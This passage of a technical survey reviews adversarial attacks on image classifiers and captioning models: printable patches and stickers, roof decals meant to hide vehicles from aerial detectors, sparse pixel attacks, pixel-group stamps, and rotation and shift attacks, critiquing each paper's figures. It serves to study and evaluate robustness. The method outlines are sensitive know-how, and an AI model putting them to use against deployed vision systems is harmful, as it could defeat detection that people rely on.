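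The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, then "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the sticker was added to the table. The patch had some effect on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not trained it against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

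### A smaller patch away from the object

Karmon and colleagues tested how small a visible patch could be, using digital patches rather than printed ones. Their patch was a square of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, or 2 per cent of the area, and they usually placed it near a corner to avoid the main object. Their search raises the target label's score while lowering the score of the label that currently scores highest.

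Much of their work lets patch values go outside the range from 0 to 1, which they compare to shining a bright torch into someone's eyes. The result isn't an image under the definition used here, and no camera or file could supply it, so these figures show how the network responds to impossible input.

The first experiment fitted each patch to one image, one position and one target label, with out-of-range values allowed. In 79 per cent of 110 cases, the image was classified as the target with at least 90 per cent confidence. The target ranked first in 91 per cent of cases, and the label changed in 98 per cent. Elsewhere the paper reports 75 successes out of 100 for single-image patches, without explaining the difference. The 79 per cent figure is better to cite because its criterion for success is stated, and the difference is small.

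Moving one of these patches by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. A patch also stopped working when moved to another image, unless a border of the original picture was moved with it.

In the second experiment, Karmon and colleagues drew a random image and position at every step, much as Brown's group had done. They made patches for 14 target labels and pasted each patch into the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

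| Result in the corner | Out-of-range values allowed | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Target label, at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label no longer first | 100% | 78.9% |

The right-hand column is the fair comparison with other patches, and its results are still striking for patches that cover only 2 per cent of the picture. When the group slid the out-of-range patches across whole images, the patches reached 90 per cent confidence at 83 per cent of positions, nearly twice the rate in the corner. Some of those positions cover the object, which probably helps.

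The averages also combine very different results for different target labels. On banana photographs, the valid-range "baseball" patch gave its target an average score of 0.98, and the "volcano" patch only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a volcano is recognisable mainly by its overall shape, which is hard to fit into a small square, while a baseball has distinctive local detail. Results depended on the original image too, and nearly every patch failed on photographs of academic gowns.

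### The dispute over salience

Brown and colleagues believed that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. They reasoned that a photograph may show several things but has only one label in the training data, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient. They did not test this explanation directly.

Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch dominates the network's decision by repairing patched images. They adjusted the whole image along the gradient until the network returned the original label, and recorded how much each pixel had to change. They reasoned that if the patch did dominate, most of the repair would happen there. In one image, a patch had made the network label a sports car an "iPod" with 98 per cent confidence. The repair strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch.

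They then found the most heavily repaired 42 by 42 window in each of 2,800 patched images. This window overlapped the patch in 0.13 to 0.7 per cent of images on most measures, and in a little over 5 per cent on the most favourable ones. A window placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7 per cent of the time, so on most measures the most heavily repaired window overlapped the patch less often than a random one would.

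Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that this invalidated the claim about salience is too strong, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to further changes, not how much a region has already contributed. In the linear model from the previous section, the gradient is w for every image, so the repair map would look the same with or without a patch. Yet the patch could be responsible for the entire change in score, which is the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − xᵢ) over its pixels.

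The patch caused the error in the ordinary sense, since nothing else in the picture changed. The repair test shows that the smallest change that restores the right label is usually a change to the object. The two groups also studied different patches, one several times larger than the other. Neither explanation has much direct support from these two papers.

### Where the patch lands

Later researchers have mostly studied when patches succeed. Pintor and colleagues published ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels so that others would not have to compute their own. Each patch is aimed at a different label, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". The team optimised the patches on three older networks at once, with random shifts and rotations, and pasted them into 5,000 images.

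On the three networks used to optimise them, the patches produced the target label for 26 to 61 per cent of images. On three other ordinary networks, they produced it for only 2 to 11 per cent but still caused other errors, lowering accuracy by about 20 to 28 percentage points. Three networks adversarially trained against faint noise almost never gave the target label, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 points.

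*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) varied the position of the same ten patches. Its dataset, PatchMap, records the output of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, as each patch moves over ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels. A position is successful if the classifier gives any wrong label. The table gives the share of images with at least one successful position.

| Patch side | Area of image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
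|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The largest "plate" patch fooled the same network on 39 per cent of images when placed at a random position. An attacker who can choose the position for each image is therefore much stronger than one who can't, even with the same patch.

The paper also proposes a shortcut that needs no access to the classifier. The attacker runs a separate model that outlines objects, then puts the patch where it covers as much of one object as possible. With the largest "plate" patch on four ordinary classifiers, this beat random placement by six or seven points.

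The high figures for tiny patches may partly result from what the patch hides rather than from its pattern. An attack can try thousands of positions, and some images are so close to a decision boundary that hiding one detail would change their classification. The tables include no control with a plain grey square, so it is unclear how much of the 69 per cent is due to the pattern. The shortcut has the same problem, since it works by covering the object.

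The description of the test as exhaustive is also doubtful. A full sweep would take about 19 billion runs of the classifier, but the paper reports about 110 million, under 1 per cent of that. The paper says that positions where the patch would stick out of the frame were discarded, but even the largest patch fits at more than half of the positions, so this can't explain the gap.

### One patch from many viewpoints

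Pasting a patch into a photograph at random angles still tests it only on flat pictures. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested fixed patches inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. They photographed a scene from many sides and fitted a model made of small coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), which can produce the view from a new camera position. They optimised a patch for one view, attached it to the object's surface in the reconstruction and moved the camera.

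To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then compared the printed patch's success with that of the reconstruction from the same camera positions, and with that of a flat overlay, which warps the patch and pastes it onto the picture.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Reconstruction |
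|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| all | all | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

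Close up and from the side, the pasted overlay succeeded 60 per cent of the time, but the printed patch almost never worked. This casts doubt on claims about physical attacks that are based only on pasted patches. Between 1 and 3 metres, however, the printed patch worked best at the steepest angles, so its success did not simply decline with angle.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3 per cent consistency between reconstruction and reality. That figure is 100 minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so it could be 100 per cent even if the two disagreed about most individual images. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, which raises the figure. Beyond 3 metres the reconstruction overstated success by about 15 to 17 points, so the larger experiments concentrate on shorter distances.

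Those experiments used 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 views of each. Success was highest near the view the patch was optimised for and dropped as the camera moved away. Patches optimised without expectation over transformation had almost no success from other views. Most of the improvement from this method came from randomly changing position, scale and perspective during optimisation, while random blur and camera noise alone added almost nothing.

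Penalizing the patch's L2 size, by contrast, had little effect on where the patch worked. The patches didn't seem to need unlimited magnitude, which supports treating it as allowed rather than required.

### What printing costs the attacker

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, so many papers use a generic list of printable colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their own printer produced. The printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones.

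One study designed decals for vehicle roofs that were meant to stop a model from finding the vehicle in simulated aerial images taken from almost directly above. Most of the models were segmentation models, which label every pixel. The main comparison was between decals limited to the measured colours and decals free to use a standard set of screen colours. Both kinds used the same 17 optimisation settings, and each kind was optimised three times and tested on 11 models.

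The printable decals were, as expected, weaker against some models, but they were stronger against others. Their success rate fell by about 12 percentage points against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its category from a text prompt. It rose from 65.5 to 77.5 per cent against DeepLabv3 and from 10.6 to 14.7 per cent against SegFormer-B0. Shrestha and colleagues then tried 11 more decals with other palettes and found that neither the vividness nor the number of colours explained the gain. It is unknown why the printer's particular colours helped.

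Comparing the decals with controls shows how much the optimised pattern contributed. Against the object detector FCOS, the printable decal succeeded on 5.3 per cent of vehicles, and a decal of the same size with no optimisation succeeded on 4.9 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent attack came from putting something on the roof. The pattern's apparent contribution also depends on which control is used. Against SegFormer-B0, the printable decal in the main run reached 12.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the unoptimised decal and 8.2 per cent for a plain grey square. The pattern looks very effective compared with the unoptimised decal, but only modestly effective compared with the grey square.

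The physical test found no transfer within the simulated range of altitudes. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, at distances that correspond to that range. None succeeded. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.3 per cent for n = 21. The simulated rate they compare it with is 12.1 per cent, so the test can't show that printing made the decals fail. The bound is probably too tight as well, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose once raises it to about 35 per cent.

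### What reuse costs the attacker

A further test by Shrestha and colleagues separates how much printing weakens the attack from how much using one decal everywhere weakens it. On 24 simulated images, they compared decals optimised for all the training images with decals optimised for each image alone. The last two columns give the share of vehicle pixels that SegFormer-B0 stopped labelling as vehicle.

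| Decal | Vehicles lost | Pixels lost under the decal | Pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images, printable | 42% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| One for all images, any colours | 58% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One per image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One per image, any colours | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Using one decal for all images instead of one per image weakened the attack more than the printing constraints did. The single-image results are an upper bound, since those decals faced no random transformations and Shrestha and colleagues scored them on the images they were made for. No real attacker could print a new decal for every frame of a video. Still, the result is a good reason to keep reuse out of the definition of a patch, because two attacks with the same mask and the same free choice of colours can differ enormously in strength depending on how many images one pattern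 must work on.

It also bears on the dispute over salience. Brown's group expected that a patch used against a segmentation model would not affect the model's output for the rest of the picture. The shared decals came close to that, but the single-image decals did not. The comparison is indirect because the decals were designed to make the model miss a vehicle, not to be classified as a toaster.

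Shrestha and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that support a chosen label, to map SegFormer-B0's evidence for "vehicle". The shared decals weakened the evidence beneath them and did not draw it towards themselves. The group takes this as evidence against the idea that a patch diverts attention. But a map of the evidence for "vehicle" would not show whether a decal looked strongly like something else, so salience could still explain patches designed to produce a particular label.

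## Changes to a few scattered pixels

An attacker can also change a few pixels in different parts of the image. Such a sparse perturbation has a small support, as a patch does, but the altered pixels may lie anywhere, as they do in noise. Its constraint set limits only their number:

all x' with ‖x' − x‖₀ ≤ k and every value between 0 and 1

The L0 set of size k contains every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. Each of these pixels can take any colour, so a changed pixel usually differs from the original by far more than the 4/255 limit for faint noise. The change isn't a patch either, unless the pixels form one connected region.

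k is a number of pixels in the one-pixel attack and in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), but a number of colour values in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024).

It is hard to name an attacker who could change a few scattered pixels but not the rest. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, suggest raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign, and Zhong and Liu suggest broken pixels in an LED screen. But a raindrop usually covers a connected group of camera pixels, and someone who can edit single pixels in a file can edit all of them. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* gives a better reason for the research, which is to learn how a network behaves along a few directions around a real photograph.

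### Every patch is a sparse perturbation

If a patch covers k pixels, the mask formula leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, so d is zero there and has a support of at most k pixels. The patch's values all lie between 0 and 1, so the altered image meets both conditions and belongs to the L0 set of size k.

The reverse already fails at k = 2. Suppose the attacker changes the top left and bottom right pixels of the 224 by 224 image. Any connected region that includes both has at least 224 pixels, even if pixels that touch only at a corner count as neighbours, so a two-pixel patch cannot make this change. At k = 1 the two sets are the same, so the one-pixel attack is also the smallest possible patch attack.

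The L0 set is far larger than the set of square patches covering the same number of pixels. In a 224 by 224 image, a 50 by 50 square can start in any of 175 columns and 175 rows, which gives 175² = 30,625 positions. An attacker who may pick any 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels has more than 10^4,300 choices.

A patch of k pixels is also a sparse perturbation of k pixels, so the most damaging sparse perturbation of that size is at least as damaging as the best patch. Researchers' sparse attacks may still do less damage than their patch attacks, because a search can miss the most damaging perturbation.

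### Why the search is difficult

For a linear score, the search is easy because each pixel's gain is independent of the others. The attacker ranks the pixels by how much changing each one can raise the score, then changes the top k. For example, a grey image might have three pixels with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and weights 3, −1 and 2. Raising the first pixel to the maximum of 1 adds 0.3 to the score, lowering the second to 0 adds 0.5, and raising the third to 1 adds 1.6. The third pixel is the best choice even though the first has the largest weight, because the first can rise by only 0.1.

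In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others are changed. Two changes that do nothing separately may change the label together, so ranking pixels individually can't identify the best combination. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels but about 9 trillion possible sets of five. Modas et al. and Cinà et al. both note that finding the smallest sparse perturbation is NP-hard.

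Projected gradient descent, which works well for noise, is also poorly suited to the set of images with at most k changed pixels. Projecting onto this set is simple, since it means keeping the k pixels with the largest changes and restoring the rest. But a small step rarely alters which k pixels those are, so the search tends to stay with its first selection. The set is also not convex. If only one pixel may change, the midpoint between two images that each have a different pixel changed is outside the set, because it has two changed pixels.

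### Three early searches

Papernot and colleagues' 2016 saliency-map attack, JSMA, is greedy. It uses gradients to estimate how much changing each value would help fool the classifier, changes the most promising values, and repeats. Modas and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests because it considers values in pairs, and a 224 by 224 image has about 11 billion pairs.

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which needs no gradients, only the probabilities that the network returns. A candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search has four steps:

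1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. For each one, create a child by taking a random candidate and adding half the difference between two others. (The paper prints a sum instead of a difference, apparently by mistake.)
3. Test each child against its parent and keep whichever brings the network closer to the error.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, or stop early once the attack has clearly worked.

That is at most about 40,000 queries per attack. Trying every colour at every position of a CIFAR-10 image would take 17 billion.

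The abstract's 68.36 per cent success rate for CIFAR-10 was measured on a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, in which many images had already been rotated, blurred or given random bad pixels. Against three networks on the original test set, the attack succeeded on 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 per cent of images. Against AlexNet, an early network, it succeeded on 16.04 per cent of ImageNet images, and the wrong label had an average probability of only 22.91 per cent. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), counts successes only on images that the network had classified correctly.

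SparseFool replaces the L0 count with the L1 norm, which gradients can handle. For a linear score, an L1 budget goes to the value with the largest weight, as the dual norm implies, so the result should be sparse. The attack works as follows:

1. Use a fast L2 attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Treat the boundary as flat there, and use the gradients to find a weight for each value.
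3. Change the value with the largest weight by just enough to reach the flat boundary.
4. If that value hits 0 or 1 first, leave it there and move to the next largest weight.
5. If the true boundary curves away and the label hasn't changed, start again from the new image.

Step 4 was essential. When Modas and colleagues ignored the valid range of pixel values, they fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing 0.037 per cent of the pixels, but the success rate fell to 13 per cent after they clipped the results to that range.

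In the three-pixel image, minimizing the L1 norm changes more pixels than necessary. Suppose the attacker has to raise the score by 1. SparseFool's rule raises the first pixel by 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the score, and then raises the third by 0.35, which adds the remaining 0.7. The total change is 0.45 over two pixels. Raising the third pixel alone by 0.5 would also have worked, and that change is smaller in L0, though larger in L1.

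To compare all three methods, Modas and colleagues gave JSMA a random target label but counted any wrong label as a success, and they let the one-pixel attack change more pixels until it succeeded. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

| Dataset and network | JSMA | One-pixel attack, extended | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4.85%, 0.7 s | 9.43%, 310 s | 1.66%, 0.1 s |
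| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 2.25%, 6.3 s | 0.15%, 103 s | 1.07%, 0.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.91%, 8.7 s | 0.20%, 167 s | 1.27%, 0.7 s |

On CIFAR-10, evolutionary search needed to change about two pixels, compared with 11 to 13 for SparseFool, though Modas and colleagues could test the evolutionary search on only 100 images. On MNIST, it needed about 74 pixels, compared with 13 for SparseFool. Evolutionary search probably works well when changing one or two pixels is enough, and less well as the number of possible pixel combinations grows.

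On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks on every image by changing 0.14 to 0.29 per cent of the pixels, taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. For VGG-16, that is about 90 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 changed the label in only 10 to 18 per cent of cases, so the choice of pixels and colours accounts for most of the effect.

The changed pixels also don't have to stand out. When Modas and colleagues capped the size of each change, raising the cap above about 25 steps out of 255 barely changed the number of pixels needed. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a five-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 with an average change of 19 steps per channel.

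### Gradient searches for the L0 set

Cinà and colleagues start from a smooth stand-in for the L0 count:

d₁²/(d₁² + σ) + d₂²/(d₂² + σ) + … + dₙ²/(dₙ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, nearly a full count. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and no change adds nothing. Because the sum has a gradient everywhere, the attack can reduce both the sum and the classifier's margin for the correct label at the same time. Doing only this produces tiny changes to every value, so after each step the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model misclassifies the image and lowers it when the model classifies the image correctly. It keeps the successful image with the fewest changed values.

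On four defended CIFAR-10 models, the median perturbation changed 11 to 32 of an image's 3,072 values, depending on the model. On ImageNet, the median was 5 values for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 3, 13 and 23 for three defended models. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing zero changes, which lowers the median for less accurate models. This may be why one defended model appears to need fewer changes than the ordinary one.

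SparseFool did much worse in the same tests than it had earlier. Modas and colleagues had needed to change a median of 2.44 per cent of pixels, about 25, to fool a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity noise. On a different defended network, Cinà and colleagues recorded a median of 3,072 values for SparseFool, which is the entire image, and 11 for their own attack. Early estimates of how many changed pixels a network can tolerate therefore depended partly on how well the attack searched for small changes.

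Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation in two:

d = m ⊙ p

The list p holds the changes, and the mask m selects the k pixels where they apply. The attack updates p with the same sign steps as projected gradient descent. Since m contains only zeros and ones, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores along their gradient, and sets m to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the selection stays the same for three rounds, it draws new random scores to avoid getting stuck as ordinary projection does.

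Sparse-PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9 per cent to zero by changing 20 pixels in each image, or 2 per cent of them. SparseFool left accuracy at 17.5 per cent. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, changing 200 pixels reduced accuracy from 83.0 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

Gradients are still a poor guide for the search on some models. Zhong and Liu trained one CIFAR-10 network on their own sparse attacks. Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients, left its accuracy at 75 to 76 per cent, whereas Sparse-RS, a random search without gradients, left it at 36.2 per cent. Zhong and Liu therefore recommend running both and counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

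Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat its competitors, including Sparse-PGD, in 17 of 18 comparisons with a fixed budget. But they measured the budget in colour values, whereas Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to select whole pixels. Cinà and colleagues also ran Sparse-PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Their result holds for that setting but doesn't show which attack is stronger when the budget k is measured in pixels.

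### Why a small L1 norm need not mean few pixels

SparseFool relies on L1 attacks being sparse. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by varying p in the ℓp norm from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They used nine classifiers, five convolutional and four transformers, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. For every combination, they chose the budget that lowered accuracy to a third of its normal level. This makes the comparison fair, because a weaker attack could look sparser just by doing less.

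They measured sparsity in two ways that give little weight to tiny changes. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 when all values change equally and approaches 1 when a single value accounts for the whole change. The Hoyer measure is

(√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1)

which rescales the ratio of L1 to L2 that Shirian and colleagues square to get their effective number of changed values. For the three perturbations of the 224 by 224 image, the formulas give:

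| Perturbation | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| A: faint noise everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| B: 50 by 50 patch | 0.950 | 0.779 |
| C: one pixel | 0.99998 | 0.998 |

Smoothness depends on how the changes are arranged in the image, unlike both of these measures and the Lp norms. Duhme and colleagues measured it in three ways. They blurred the perturbation and recorded how much it changed, did the same after removing its high frequencies instead, and predicted each pixel from the slope of the perturbation around its neighbours and recorded the error.

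Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near p = 1.4. Sparsity mostly fell as p increased, but it peaked near p = 1.3. This peak was only local for ordinarily trained models, but for adversarially trained models, p = 1.3 gave the sparsest perturbations. That is surprising because researchers use p = 1 to get sparse attacks.

Part of the surprise may come from a change of algorithm. The group used an attack called ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and one called AFW for every larger p, starting at 1.01. ℓ1-APGD probably gives less sparse perturbations than AFW does at p = 1.01. The paper states this in one passage, and a later passage reports a direct count in which ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most models. That later passage opens with the opposite claim, which is probably a slip.

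Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the switch. The switch can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not a change around 1.3, because the values on both sides of 1.3 all come from AFW. They also say that AFW becomes numerically unstable even closer to 1, so a poor search near 1 is another possible cause. The group rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so the curves don't show the peak's absolute size.

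The paper recommends p between 1.3 and 1.5 as the best compromise, with convolutional networks clustered near 1.3 and most transformers at 1.4 to 1.5. This recommendation depends a good deal on the selection rule, which picks the p whose lowest score across the rescaled measures is highest. Because low values of p score badly on smoothness and p = 2 scores badly on sparsity, the rule was almost certain to pick a value in between.

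Attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels when used against vision transformers, and nearly all of them when used against adversarially trained models. An attacker who may change only a fixed number of pixels needs a search method that enforces that limit.

### From scattered pixels to patches

Some attacks count groups of pixels instead of single ones. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) was an early example, and Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta published another in 2023. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) divides the image into groups and minimises

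attack loss + λ × (number of groups that d touches)

with a cap on the change to each value. Here λ is the price of a group. Once the attacker has paid for one, further changes inside it cost nothing, so the altered pixels tend to cluster. Heshmati, Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, handle colour values, pixels and larger groups with one formula, and let the groups overlap.

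Zhong and Liu fix the number of pixel groups instead of penalizing it. Their attack chooses positions in the image and changes a region of the same shape at each one. If the shape is a single pixel, this is the L0 set, which limits only how many pixels change. A single large square is an ordinary patch, and several smaller squares fall between these two cases. The shape can also be a row, a column or a letter.

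With 2,500 pixels to spend on the 224 by 224 image, the attacker could have any of these budgets:

| Stamp | Number of stamps | Ways to place them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 1 | 30,625 |
| 25 by 25 | 4 | about 10^17 |
| 5 by 5 | 100 | about 10^310 |
| 1 by 1 | 2,500 | more than 10^4,300 |

Each constraint set contains the one above it, because four squares of side 25 tile a square of side 50, and the same holds for each later row. There is no natural point in this sequence where patches end and scattered pixels begin. Defining a patch as one connected region puts the line after the first row. That line is clear but somewhat arbitrary, since placing four stickers is more like placing one than like recolouring 2,500 separate dots.

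Stamps can also be faint. Zhong and Liu tested a letter "A" that covers 1,747 pixels, 3.5 per cent of the image, with every change capped at 8/255. It reduced an ordinary ImageNet-100 network's accuracy from 83.0 to 2.0 per cent. A disc of 208 pixels with the same cap reduced accuracy only to 44.2 per cent. In these tests, attackers could make up for a smaller area with stronger changes, as raising the disc's cap to 64/255 reduced accuracy to 8.8 per cent.

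### When a few patches beat thousands of scattered pixels

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a model that writes image captions, by looking for one perturbation that would make it caption any picture with a chosen word. BLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a 384 by 384 pixel picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes each square as a unit. The attack finds the squares that receive the most attention inside the network and optimises their contents on a small set of photographs. Parekh then tested each word on 50 new images.

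Changing 7 squares produced the chosen caption in 94 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the type of word. This altered 1,792 pixels, or 1.2 per cent of the picture. The paper counts 577 patches, but a 384 by 384 image has only 576 such squares. The extra one is presumably the summary token that vision transformers add.

A sparse variant, which could spread its changes over the whole picture, needed far more. Parekh tried six of the same words with both methods, and averaging over those six gives a direct comparison:

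| Squares changed | Pixels | Success | Scattered pixels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 62% | 30,000 | 62% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 84% | 40,000 | 85% |
| 7 | 1,792 | 94% | 50,000 | 95% |

The sparse variant used 28 to 39 times as many pixels to succeed equally often. Yet the L0 set of size 30,000 contains every image that the attacker can make with seven squares. The set therefore contains a successful perturbation at least 94 per cent of the time, but the sparse search found one only 62 per cent of the time. This gap reflects how well the two searches work and isn't evidence against the inclusion.

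Parekh doesn't explain the gap, but the design of the network suggests a reason. An attacker who controls a whole square controls everything the network receives from that part of the picture, and can make it nearly the same in every photograph. If 50,000 pixels were spread evenly across the picture, the attacker would control only about 87 of the 256 pixels in each square, and the rest would still vary from photograph to photograph. Changes to whole squares are therefore likely to be effective, and the patch attack is restricted to those.

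The sparse runs also used larger batches, more steps and a different weight on the attention term. Parekh tried no sparse budget below 30,000 pixels, so the paper's minimum of about 20 per cent is only the smallest budget tested. The evidence is also limited to one captioning model, and several of the paper's references are placeholders with "Author" in place of a name.

The same pattern appears in Zhong and Liu's results, which are more controlled because the number of pixels is nearly equal. The last two columns give the accuracy under their strongest combination of attacks.

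| Network | No attack | Scattered pixels | Two square patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% (20 pixels) | 1.7% (18 pixels) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks | 89.8% | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (18 pixels) |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% (200 pixels) | 4.0% (200 pixels) |
| ImageNet-100, trained on sparse attacks | 86.2% | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (200 pixels) |

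Two patches of 10 by 10 pixels are also a sparse perturbation of 200 pixels, so a good search over scattered pixels should do at least as much damage as the patches. It did slightly more on the ordinary networks, but much less on the networks trained against sparse attacks. The true accuracy of the last network against 200 scattered pixels is therefore at most 10.0 per cent, and the search over scattered pixels overstated it by at least 51 points.

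Zhong and Liu interpret this as a failure to withstand types of perturbation that weren't used in training. But the patches were within the constraint set that training was meant to cover, so it is at least as much a failure of the search that supplied the training examples. Anyone who reports accuracy under an L0 budget should also run patch attacks with the same number of pixels, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both the sparse and the patch attacks.

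## Geometric, colour and semantic changes

An attacker can also tilt, bend or recolour a photograph, or change the hair of the person in it. Every altered image can be written as x + d, where x is the original image and d is the change in its pixel values. For a tilted 224 × 224 colour photograph, d is a list of 150,528 numbers. The term "additive", which researchers often use for other attacks to contrast them with these, therefore doesn't distinguish the two groups.

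The difference lies in the constraint set. For noise, the set limits the size of d. For the attacks in this section, it usually consists of the images that some transformation T can produce:

all x' = T(x; t), with the parameters t in a permitted range

If T shifts the image, t consists of the horizontal and vertical distances. There is still a d, but it varies from image to image and has no set limit.

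Limiting d instead would not work, even for a shift of one pixel. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, point out that such a shift can produce a large L2 distance although the picture looks the same. The distance depends on the picture. If neighbouring values differ by 0.05 (root mean square), the shifted 224 by 224 image is 19.4 away from the original, compared with 12.2 for the faint noise of perturbation A. If the picture shows black and white stripes one pixel wide, nearly every value changes by 1 and the distance is about 388, the largest possible. An L-infinity budget would not work either. Any photograph with a sharp edge between black and white needs a budget of 1 to allow the shift, and that budget allows every image, including the fire engine.

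### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker turn an image about its centre by an angle θ and then shift it. The pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

where δu and δv are the shifts. They allowed up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10 per cent of the image size, which they set at 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

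An attacker has only three numbers to choose (the horizontal shift, the vertical shift and the angle of rotation), so they can search the whole range. Engstrom and colleagues tried five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under this grid search and under weaker attacks.

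| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search works well for noise but was poor at finding damaging rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps did slightly less damage than a single random transformation. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many peaks, most of them low, where a gradient search can get stuck. For noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points ended at similar losses.

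Rotating a photograph also pushes its corners out of the frame, which can cut off part of the object, but this cropping doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8 to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6 to 15.4 per cent on ImageNet.

*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) objects that these transformations are typically large enough to notice. A 30-degree tilt is certainly noticeable. That matters if the attack has to go unnoticed, but a network that mislabels a tilted cat has still made a mistake. The loss of 32 points on CIFAR-10 from one random transformation also suggests that a badly aligned camera could cause errors without any attacker.

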